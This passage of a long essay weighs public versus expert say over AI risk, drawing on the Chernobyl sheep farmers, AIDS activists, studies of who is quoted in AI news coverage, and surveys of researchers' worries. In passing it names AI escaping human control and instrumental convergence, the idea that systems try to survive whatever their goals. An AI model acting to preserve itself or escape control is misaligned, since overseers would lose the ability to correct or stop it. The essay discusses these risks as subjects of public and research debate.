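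Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a similar argument about AI in The Conversation in 2023. They wrote that technology companies can explain what AI can do, but that which uses a society should allow depends on its values. They pointed to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where scientists and policymakers decided the future of research on transplanting genes between organisms with very little public involvement. The researchers think a broader group would also have discussed cost and access, and that this might have made today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease affordable. One meeting may not have had that much influence on prices half a century later, although patients do tend to ask about cost. In the team's 2020 survey, 64.6% of American adults said the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology, and 27.8% said scientists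 should be able to do research without consulting the public.

But people can't sensibly accept or refuse a risk without some idea of how large it is and what they would get in return. Someone who would tolerate a 0.1% chance of catastrophe but not a 10% chance needs to know which one they face. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on how AI companies describe the future, argues that public deliberation about trade-offs assumes people can know them in advance, and that with the most advanced AI they can't. Delaney's doctors could at least learn from the drug's effects on other patients.

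The experts don't know the trade-offs either, which weakens this objection. If nobody knows them, the public's ignorance is no reason to let one group decide. People can also state their values conditionally. A citizen can say that no company should release a system with more than a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, and leave others to work out whether a particular system exceeds that limit. If nobody can work that out, whether to wait or go ahead is also a question of values.

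Delaney's example is also misleading because the feet at risk were his own. Anyone who accepted a large risk from AI for its benefits would also be accepting it for other people, who may disagree. Discussion may not resolve that disagreement. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) asked 28 Montreal residents to rate and rank pictures of streets, partly in small discussion groups. Discussion brought them closer together on some criteria but did not end their disagreements. If people can't agree on which streets are welcoming, they are unlikely to agree on a tolerable chance of extinction. A majority vote would produce a decision, but it would also let 51% of voters risk the lives of the other 49%.

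### What farmers and patients knew

In May 1986, thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* draws on interviews with the sheep farmers affected. Scientists said at first that there would be no effects. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. Across Britain, such restrictions affected more than 4 million sheep and about 9,000 farms, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

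The scientists expected contamination to fall quickly because they had studied caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it so that plants can't absorb it. But the soil of the Cumbrian hills is acid peat, where plants kept absorbing the caesium and passing it to the lambs that ate them. Levels stayed high, and the scientists kept advising farmers to wait a little longer before selling. Farmers who followed the advice lost compensation because they had not sold in time.

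The farmers could have prevented some of the scientists' other mistakes. Officials suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but hill farms have so little valley grass that, one farmer said, it would "be reduced to a desert in days". To test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into treated plots on the hillside. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition in a pen and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

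Wynne's case shows that laypeople can know things that scientists need, but the farmers' knowledge had limits. They understood sheep, fences and grazing, but the most damaging mistake was about the chemistry of peat. Ecologists told Wynne they had known the contamination would last, but the government's advisers had ignored them. Many farmers believed that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site and not from Chernobyl. Scientists confidently dismissed this, then admitted that only about half was from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield, then called Windscale.

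American AIDS activists had more success than the farmers, because scientists eventually listened to them. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they gained voting seats on the government committees that oversaw trials of AIDS drugs. Large demonstrations got them attention, but they had to learn the science to be useful on a committee. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. A virologist recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk, but he later considered Harrington "a very sophisticated important contributor".

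The activists' best argument was about the design of trials. Researchers wanted clean data, so they often excluded patients who had taken other medicines. Terry Sutton, who was in danger of going blind from an infection, could not join one trial because he had already tried another drug for it. His roommate put off treatment to stay eligible. Other patients lied to get into trials, or secretly took extra drugs once they were in, so the rules were making the data less clean. Some medical researchers already favoured trials that resembled ordinary practice, so the activists were joining an existing scientific argument. They contributed what they knew about what people with a fatal disease will do to get a drug that might save them.

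It was less clear whom the activists spoke for. Most of the leading ones were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one activist later told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Whether activists are representative matters much more when they say what patients want than when they report that patients are lying to researchers, because that report is useful whoever makes it.

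### Experience instead of citizenship

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) accept both stories but reject the conclusion that many of their colleagues drew from them. The farmers' knowledge is often called "lay expertise", meaning relevant knowledge held by people without formal credentials. Collins and Evans think this term contradicts itself, because the farmers were experts who lacked certificates. There were few such farmers, and most of the British public knew even less about hill sheep than the ministry's scientists did.

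Collins and Evans ask readers to imagine that London financiers had bought the sheep farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had a right to be heard because they owned the sheep, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. Anyone with a stake in a decision can therefore claim a political say in it, but a say in the technical questions should depend on relevant experience, which nobody has just by being a citizen.

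Collins and Evans also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a useful conversation with people who work in it. The farmers could have contributed but did not speak the scientists' language, and the scientists made little effort to learn theirs. Collins and Evans suggest that someone who could talk easily with both groups could have represented the farmers. Harrington succeeded because he learned the researchers' language himself.

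Their rule sometimes calls for less public involvement. In July 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Other experts noticed that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. The wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and the rails could have pierced the flask. Hardly anyone watching at home could have known this, and a member of the public who reads that an AI model passed its safety tests is in much the same position.

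For AI, the rule would give a technical voice to researchers who train, test or study advanced models, regardless of fame or prizes. Collins and Evans group scientists outside their own specialism with the general public, so Hinton and LeCun would both qualify on how neural networks learn, but not on how governments will respond to a warning.

Some people with no scientific credentials would qualify too. They might include self-taught hackers who find ways around a model's safeguards, content moderators who know what automatic filters miss, and nurses who have seen what happens on a ward when a hospital introduces a diagnostic system. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, count the experience of affected communities as one of seven kinds of expertise that AI governance needs, though they admit it is unclear how to choose a community's legitimate representatives. For everyday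 products, the group could be very large. Collins and Evans regard the users of cars and computers as part of the expertise behind those machines, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* similarly argues that AI operators cannot fully understand how a system behaves in the world without hearing from its users.

The rule is much less helpful for extinction, because nobody has experience of a machine that permanently escapes human control. Collins and Evans call the study of global warming a "reflexive historical science", because it concerns a single course of events that nobody can rerun in a laboratory, and because the outcome depends on what people do about it. Both reasons also apply to AI risk. On such questions, Collins and Evans want experts on politics and policy to join the technical discussion, which would considerably widen a debate that computer scientists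 have dominated.

Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised Collins and Evans for starting from the small groups of specialists who settle scientific controversies. Jasanoff (2003) also responded to them, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*. Her warning about societies that never ask the questions people care about applies here, because somebody has to decide which questions are technical. Specialists who answer yes to a technical-sounding question such as "Is this model safe?" have already decided how safe is safe enough. Collins and Evans recognise part of the problem when they say that specialists may be working on different questions from those that concern the public, and may have different views about acceptable risk. Their division works best when someone has first separated the facts from the values, and people without technical knowledge may have to help do that.

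### When a larger group reasons better

Collins and Evans assume that people without relevant experience have nothing to add to a technical judgement. Some simple algebra shows that they might.

Suppose several people estimate how much a price will change, in per cent, and the group's answer is the average of their estimates. Measure each error as the square of its distance from the truth. Then:

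group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared difference between each estimate and the group's average, so it measures how much people differ. To prove the identity, we split each person's error into two parts: the difference between their estimate and the group's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. When we square the sum of these parts and average it over the group, the cross terms disappear because differences from an average add up to zero.

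Suppose the price will rise by 10%, but three experts predict 20%, 22% and 24%. The table shows what happens when different pairs of laypeople join them.

| Estimates | Group's average | Average individual error | Variance | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: 20, 22, 24 | 22 | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |
| Experts plus 0 and 4 | 14 | 115.2 | 99.2 | 16 |
| Experts plus 30 and 34 | 26 | 283.2 | 27.2 | 256 |
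| Experts plus −4 and −2 | 12 | 156.0 | 152.0 | 4 |

The experts hardly differ from one another, so averaging their answers barely improves accuracy. Laypeople can reduce the group's error even if they are less accurate than the experts. The pair who say 0 and 4 are more accurate, and they cut the error from 144 to 16. The pair who say −4 and −2 are less accurate on average than the experts, but they cut the error to 4 because they are wrong in the opposite direction. Any two newcomers will improve this group if their average lies between −38 and 22. If their average is above 22, they make it worse, as the pair who say 30 and 34 do, even though they also make the group more diverse.

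The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* that large groups tend to govern more wisely than small ones, even when the small group's members are more capable, because a larger group has more ways of looking at a problem. Some of the benefit comes from combining judgements, as in the table, and some from discussion, where one person notices what others have missed. Nobody can tell in advance whose perspective will matter, so Landemore would include everybody or, where that is impractical, choose people by lot. She has since proposed a citizens' assembly on AI.

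The table supports her argument that the best individuals don't always make the best group. AI researchers have read the same papers and chosen the same career. If they share a mistake, adding another researcher will not correct it, but adding a nurse or a bus driver might. But the identity holds for every group, so it can't show that the public's mistakes would offset the experts'. People who have grown up with films about murderous robots might overestimate the danger more than the most worried scientist does. Nobody can tell whether the public resembles the pair who say 0 and 4 or the pair who say 30 and 34, because nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

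The identity also applies to averaged numerical estimates, whereas citizens mostly discuss and vote. Discussion can correct mistakes, but if everyone copies the most confident speaker, the variance disappears without the mistakes being corrected. The classic result on voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as central to the defence of democracy. If voters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three will be right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Adding voters has the opposite effect when each is more likely to be wrong than right, so if each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. Neither result applies to the question of how much risk to accept, because that question has no correct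 answer.

### Ignorance, capture, delay and secrecy

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that real electorates often resemble the 40% voters. In *Against Democracy*, he argues that a single vote almost never changes the result of an election, so voters have little reason to learn about politics, and most of them don't. Their errors don't cancel out, because many people make the same ones. Brennan also argues on moral grounds that citizens have a right not to live under the decisions of an incompetent electorate, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury because the verdict will be forced on them. He is willing to consider giving more political power to people who know more.

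This is a powerful argument against a referendum on whether a particular AI model is under control. Most voters would not have studied the evidence, and their mistakes would harm people who had never voted for the model. But Brennan's voters are ignorant partly because learning does them no good, whereas Harrington and his fellow activists had reason to learn because their friends were dying. Members of a small panel who know that their opinion will count also have more reason to study than voters in an electorate of millions. Brennan's argument is also weaker on questions of value than on questions of fact. It does not support the present arrangement either, because AI companies did not get their power by passing a test of political wisdom.

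Opening a decision to the public may also give the best-organised groups control of it. Collins and Evans give the example of AD-X2, a battery additive that went on sale in the 1940s. When scientific advisers found that it had no significant effect, its supporters in industry and among ordinary users lobbied so hard that the director of America's National Bureau of Standards lost his job. He got it back after scientists protested, but the additive stayed on sale until the mid-1960s. AI companies, or groups that want to stop them, could run similar campaigns.

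Experts face pressure too. Carnegie Council cites Meredith Whittaker's argument that big technology companies largely determine what AI research is done because they dominate universities and the panels that advise governments. It also recounts how Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, over her complaints about bias and a paper she co-wrote on the hazards of training language models on vast amounts of text. Excluding the public would leave organised interests in the debate and give the companies less opposition.

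Participation also takes time. Collins and Evans warn that referring technical decisions to the widest democratic process risks paralysis, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* accepts that the speed of AI development is an obstacle to public deliberation. A citizens' panel couldn't help in the first hours after a dangerous system escaped, but it could decide in advance who should have the power to shut the system down. Public involvement doesn't always slow things down, either. AIDS activists began by demanding that regulators approve drugs faster. Consultation can also give early warning of trouble. Researchers at Lancaster University who studied public attitudes in 1996 predicted the British row over genetically modified food a year or two before it broke out.

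Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to solve. People may need to see a model's answers to testers to judge whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but publishing those answers could give instructions to the people the tests are meant to guard against. A few citizens could examine such material after security checks, but everyone else would have to trust them. Even someone who wants the public to decide as much as possible would therefore have to accept some secrecy.

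But officials can use the same excuse to hide their own failures. The authorities kept much about the 1957 Windscale fire secret, and it was not until 1990 that a television programme revealed the reactor had been running with faults that may have spread contamination even before the fire. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they did not believe what scientists were telling them about Chernobyl, many talked about the Windscale fire.

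## Who is quoted in news coverage of AI

The Cumbrian farmers could argue with the scientists who came onto their land, but hardly anyone meets an AI researcher. Most people know the experts only through journalists, who decide whom to quote. Since 2018, researchers in several countries have counted the people quoted in news coverage of AI. Company employees are usually the largest group or tied for largest, but their share ranges from under a third to two-thirds, depending on the newspapers and the counting method.

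### Britain and America before ChatGPT

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Nielsen and a colleague examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets and found that 33% of the sources came from industry and 17% from universities. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, and industry sources outnumbered government sources six to one. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

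That press release also states that a third of the articles relied on industry sources, but the researchers counted unique sources, not articles. Their count gives a professor quoted once the same weight as an executive quoted every week, so it can't show whether a few sources dominate.

In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) examined how often news coverage of AI mentioned the same academics. They used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited researchers in each of Britain and the United States who had a university email address and listed AI or one of its branches as their field. They searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets, as far back as 1980, for articles on AI that mentioned each name. They excluded one British scholar for lack of reliable data, and Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954.

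Ten people received 76.9% of the British mentions, and ten received 70% of the American ones. The search found no mention of 92 of the 149 British scholars or 84 of the 150 Americans, although these scholars had received more than half of all the citations. The ten most cited scholars in each country got only 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in America. Women made up 6% of the scholars and received 6.7% of the mentions, so the coverage roughly matched the field's gender imbalance.

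These percentages cover only mentions of 299 eminent academics. An executive with no university affiliation, or a young lecturer whom journalists often call, would not be in the sample. An article can also mention a scientist without quoting them, so the percentages don't measure how often these academics are quoted.

American newspapers relied on companies too. A 2019 study by Chuan and colleagues found company sources in about 65% of 399 articles, researchers in 29%, and other experts, such as ethics scholars, in 24% (cited in Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026, *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*). The size of the companies' lead over AI experts therefore depends partly on whether ethicists count as AI experts.

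### Whether a company job brings fame

Of the scholars Brennen and colleagues studied, 49 had paid jobs at companies. They made up 16% of the sample and had 18.3% of the citations, but received 64.8% of the news mentions.

Scholars with company jobs might attract journalists for other reasons, such as having longer careers. Brennen and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate the effect of a company job while holding citations, years of research, gender and discipline constant. Scholars with company jobs still had an estimated 34.6 times as many mentions as other scholars in Britain, and 20.6 times as many in America.

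The multiples are very uncertain. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 11 to 108 for Britain and 9 to 48 for America. The British sample has only 20 company-affiliated scholars and the American one 29, so a few heavily quoted people could change the estimates a lot. But even the low end of each range is a large effect, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

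The model showed no statistically significant relation between citations and mentions, but this is limited evidence that the two are unrelated. The British result narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.06 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. Everyone in the sample was also among the most cited people in their country, so the result doesn't show that an unknown researcher is as likely to appear in the news as a leader of the field. Some of the most cited people were physicists or geneticists who used AI in their work and owed many of their citations to papers with hundreds of co-authors. A reporter writing about AI would have little reason to call them.

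It is also unclear whether company jobs made scholars more prominent or companies hired scholars who were already prominent. Technology companies were hiring prominent academics throughout this period, and one British journalist complained that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had "bought up everybody". Brennen and colleagues recorded whether each scholar had a company job in 2019 but counted mentions back to 1980. If newspapers had quoted a professor for twenty years before Google hired her, all those mentions would be counted under industry. Comparing each person's mentions before and after the move would help separate the two explanations.

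### Newspapers since 2020

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied eight newspapers, one serious and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Eleven trained coders read articles from November 2020 to November 2022, kept the 1,588 that offered some interpretation of AI, and recorded who made each interpretive statement. Journalists made 62.6% of the statements, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Of the statements not made by journalists, business people made 36% and scientists 31%.

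Zai and colleagues then repeated the count with software that picked out names, and politicians came first with 32.8%. The software could not distinguish people who spoke from people the article only discussed, and it missed most of the journalists because reporters rarely name themselves. The same problem may affect any study that counts names, including the study of the 299 academics.

Lüders and colleagues studied 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published just after ChatGPT came out, between November 2022 and April 2024. They counted only people quoted on the subject. People from companies made up 30.1% of the 1,247 appearances and scientists 29.8%, a statistical tie. Some of the scientists did research that depended on organisations with a stake in the results, such as company laboratories. Counting them with business raises the companies'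 share to 34.4% and leaves independent scientists with 25.5%. However, the researchers could not confirm that all the reclassified scientists worked for businesses.

The German coverage was much less concentrated than the figures for academics might suggest. Of the 860 people quoted, 83% appeared only once, though the other 17% accounted for 43% of all appearances. Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman of OpenAI 32 times, together about 5% of the total. The German data cover only seventeen months and ten publications, so people had fewer chances to reappear than in the data on academics, which cover four decades and more than a hundred outlets.

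A business person isn't necessarily an AI insider. From July to September 2023, about half of the entrepreneurs quoted in the German articles spoke as people affected by AI, such as users, without specialist knowledge. A bakery owner who uses ChatGPT to write advertisements is a business source, but she isn't quoted for her experience in the technology world.

*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring company Carma, gives figures for 2025 from 12,000 articles in 37 markets. Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27%, Jensen Huang of Nvidia 13% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 4%. Carma measured coverage, not quotations. Musk and Altman together had 60% of the coverage here and 5% of the quotations in Germany, mainly because Carma compared them only with other AI leaders, whereas Lüders and colleagues compared them with everyone quoted.

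Researchers in Denmark have also examined recent coverage. Constructive Institute (2025) found that reports on AI in health relied mainly on AI experts, doctors and industry professionals. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and judged 47% positive and 21% negative. They recommend that journalists use more types of sources. However, they recorded each article's tone and topic but not who was quoted, so their figures can't show how narrow the current range of sources is.

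### "AI experts" and "outside experts"

The highest share for industry comes from a study of the *New York Times*. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in commercial technology and only 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat does not report how many articles or people these percentages are based on, and three months of one newspaper is limited evidence about the press in general.

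Barakat also examined how the newspaper described its sources. Several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Academics and campaigners tended to appear as sceptics, sometimes as unnamed "civil society groups and academics" who warned about harms. Barakat argues that these labels subtly lead readers to think that real expertise lies inside the industry.

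The word "outside" can also be flattering. A reporter who calls someone an outside expert may mean only that the person does not work for the company whose claims are being discussed, and many readers would trust the expert more for that reason. Barakat gives only one example of the phrase and did not test how readers understood it. The unnamed academics are stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because readers can look up a named executive's record but can't check that of an anonymous group.

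Lüders and colleagues sorted experts more precisely, into people with the skills to build AI, people who study how it works, and people who assess its consequences, such as lawyers, ethicists and psychologists. Builders made up 41% of the experts in the German articles, assessors 25% and those who study how AI works 20%. Two coders did not always agree on these labels, so the researchers treat the results as tentative. If the figures are about right, German readers heard from builders twice as often as from the scientists best placed to check how these systems work.

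### How reporters find their sources

Brennen and colleagues interviewed 17 British technology journalists, whose accounts help explain why reporters keep quoting the same few people. A reporter with a story due in an hour needs someone who will answer quickly and speak clearly, and a stranger may be slow, dull or impossible to understand. One journalist said that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", you tend to stick with them, perhaps for too long.

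Company press offices make reporters' work easier by sending out announcements that already contain a subject, an explanation and a quotation. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of the journalists firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Universities have press offices too, but many can't match the companies' efforts. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had readership targets, which gave them a reason to return to subjects that had attracted readers before.

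Quotations spread from one outlet to another. A tabloid reporter described rewriting information that somebody else had gathered, and called this "bridging the line with stealing". A scientist who gives one good interview may therefore appear in a dozen articles without speaking to another journalist, and each article makes the scientist easier for the next reporter to find.

Insiders can become prominent without anyone wanting to keep other people out. Journalists may quote company scientists because those scientists have a press office and have spoken well before, rather than because of what they learned inside the company. An academic with a good press officer and a talent for explanation could have some of the same advantages. Of the twelve scholars with more than 30 mentions each, nine had strong ties to industry, but two were philosophers.

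The interviews can't establish how much each habit contributes. All the journalists were based in Britain, and the researchers found some of them through other interviewees. Habits can also change. One outlet had begun recording the gender of its sources because, as one of its journalists said, "you always end up going back to certain people".

### Stories about companies

According to the Oxford press release, nearly 60% of the British articles in the 2018 study focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. A story about a company arguably ought to quote the company, so it may be reasonable that a third of the sources came from industry.

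Zai and colleagues recorded what each statement was about, so their figures allow a partial test. The table leaves out journalists, and the small remainder in each row is people from the military and the courts.

| Subject of the statement | Business | Scientists | Other experts, campaigners and citizens | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 45% | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| Technical limits and uncertainty | 28% | 38% | 26% | 6% |
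| Ethics | 30% | 37% | 23% | 6% |
| Regulation and responsibility | 26% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| AI overpowering or destroying humanity | 21% | 21% | 50% | 3% |

Companies' need to explain their own products partly accounts for how often business people are quoted. They spoke most about economics, and scientists made more statements than they did about technical limits and ethics. But business people also made more statements about regulation and public responsibility than politicians or scientists did, which the need to explain a product can't account for.

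The objection also leaves out how reporters choose stories. If they write about a new product because the company sent a press release, the company has influenced both the subject and the quotation. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, mentions Canadian researchers who found that newspapers there covered AI more as business than as science and included very few critical voices.

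Industry doesn't always have such a large place in coverage of other technologies. Lüders and colleagues list earlier studies in which scientists were prominent, often the leading group, in news about stem cells, cloning, nanotechnology and biotechnology. Business people were more central in coverage of carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from factory and power-station emissions. Lüders and colleagues suggest that companies become central to a debate once people expect a technology to make or lose money. They add that companies may be prominent in AI news because they now have much of the expertise. A reporter has to ask OpenAI how it trained a model, but could ask almost anyone else whether the model is good for schools.

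### Who speaks about the danger

Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that news coverage of AI was largely positive and concerned with economics. Nielsen cites their review and thinks the research mostly contradicts computer scientists, who often complain that the news is full of killer robots. Similarly, among the statements that Zai and colleagues collected, 1,079 presented AI as either humanity's salvation or its ruin, and about three-quarters of those predicted salvation.

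Between 2020 and 2022, journalists at these newspapers made 175 of the 277 statements about ruin in their own words. These statements included warnings that people would lose control of AI. Business people and scientists made 21 each. The proportions may have changed a great deal since then, because this was before Geoffrey Hinton left Google.

The German articles contain a hint of such a change. In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In April, builders of AI made up 35% of those quoted, and people who assess its consequences made up 18%. Both groups were quoted more than people speaking as users or as others affected by AI, who had been quoted most until then. Lüders and colleagues think the letter may have caused this shift, which did not last.

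None of these researchers has since counted who speaks in coverage of AI risk. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to identify the harms described in more than 31,000 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common. They did not classify the speakers, however, and they note that research on AI in the news rarely focuses on risks. It therefore remains uncertain how far Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun dominate news about extinction, and only surveys can show whether their colleagues agree with them.

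All of these studies also used written articles. A count of newspaper quotations would include Huang's podcast remarks about Hinton, or Jacob Coxon's resignation warning, only if a newspaper quoted them, and would not count the people who came across them directly.

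## Surveys of prominent figures, working researchers and the public

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity, so they can't all be typical of AI researchers. We can't tell from newspaper quotations which of them is typical, because most researchers never appear in a newspaper. Since 2023, several teams have surveyed large numbers of researchers. In one survey, about 3% said extinction worried them most. In another, about 40% put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. These results are compatible because one question was about researchers' greatest worry and the other was about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

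### The greatest worry

In June 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI, picked at random from a list of 165,226. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 of them in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Of these respondents, about 77% worked in universities or other research organisations, 81% were men, and a quarter worked in the United States.

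One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control was the main worry for 4.0%, and existential risk for 3.4%, or about 126 people. On this evidence, Hinton and Bengio are unusual in focusing so much on extinction.

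O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the results include only 4.3% of the people invited. People who worry about extinction may have been more or less willing to reply than others, but this probably doesn't change the results much. If they were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share who worry about extinction would be about 6.6%, and if they were twice as likely, about 1.7%. Worry about extinction would be as common as worry about malicious use only if people worried about extinction were a third as likely to reply as those who named malicious use.

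How the team sorted the answers matters more. They read every answer and assigned it to one to three of 51 categories. Someone who wrote "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" went under "safety", and someone who feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went under "disempowerment". Both sound close to what Hinton fears. Adding those two categories and "advanced AI" to existential risk and to alignment and control brings the total to 12%, with some answers counted twice. So the share of researchers whose greatest worry was losing control of advanced AI is between about 3% and 12%.

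Ananya Karanam, who did most of this sorting, writes in the subtitle of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not. But Karanam adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Karanam also reports that the figure was about the same in universities and in industry. Working for a company therefore doesn't seem to make researchers more likely to name extinction as their main fear, although "industry" includes many firms whose work is far from the most advanced AI.

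Researchers' worries vary more with what they expect AI to become. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to worry about hype (10%, compared with 2% of the first group).

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are the most uncertain about it. The variety of worries doesn't establish that, since a hundred people each certain about a different danger would produce the same variety. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

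### Worry and probability

In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers to estimate the probability of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

This is compatible with the 3.4% because people can take a risk seriously without naming it as their main worry. Asked what worries them most about their house, most homeowners would mention the mortgage or the damp, and hardly any would say fire, but many would still think a fire likely enough to buy insurance. Similarly, a researcher who is sure that AI will spread misinformation, and who gives extinction a 10% chance, might honestly name misinformation. The London survey could have produced the same 3.4% whether every researcher in it thought extinction 10% likely or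 practically impossible.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts question for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They say that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their criticism has some merit, because a person who has never thought about extinction can still type "10", and that answer will look as precise as one from someone who has studied the question for years.

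But asking researchers only for their greatest worry also loses information, because one who ranks extinction second is counted the same as one who finds the idea absurd. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless call the 3% figure a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. That claim is too strong, because how much attention a danger deserves depends on how likely and how bad it is, and the survey measured neither. The London team also had its own interests. They write that they began the project with an interest in making AI research more democratic, and their question gave everyday social harms the best chance of coming up.

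Field surveyed 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a danger can be real and still be exaggerated.

This helps answer the question from the layperson on LessWrong, who had heard both that worried experts were a very small minority and that most researchers were worried but kept quiet. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts figures. The second depends on what "worried" means. Many of Hinton's colleagues would find his estimate of about 10% reasonable, though few would rank extinction as their top concern. Many researchers agree with LeCun that the danger is overstated, but most probably wouldn't say, as he does, that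 they are not worried "at all".

Many researchers don't belong in either camp. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with only 21% of the public. People who see both would get little from a debate in which one famous scientist talks about extinction and another dismisses it.

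Company heads may be less typical than either. Several of the best-known AI companies exist to pursue artificial general intelligence, but in a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing it directly.

### Knowing the arguments

Perhaps researchers who aren't worried haven't heard the case for concern. To test this, Field asked experts how well they knew certain terms from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that systems will try to survive whatever their goals. In the detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard of it and nothing more. The study's summary instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

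Experts who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

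The link is fairly weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion.

It is also unclear whether knowing the terms makes people more concerned about AI, or whether people who are already worried read more about AI safety and learn the terms that way. About 9% of the sample were professional safety researchers, who use the terms at work and were much more concerned than the other respondents. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported the survey. Ten or so such researchers could account for some of the correlation.

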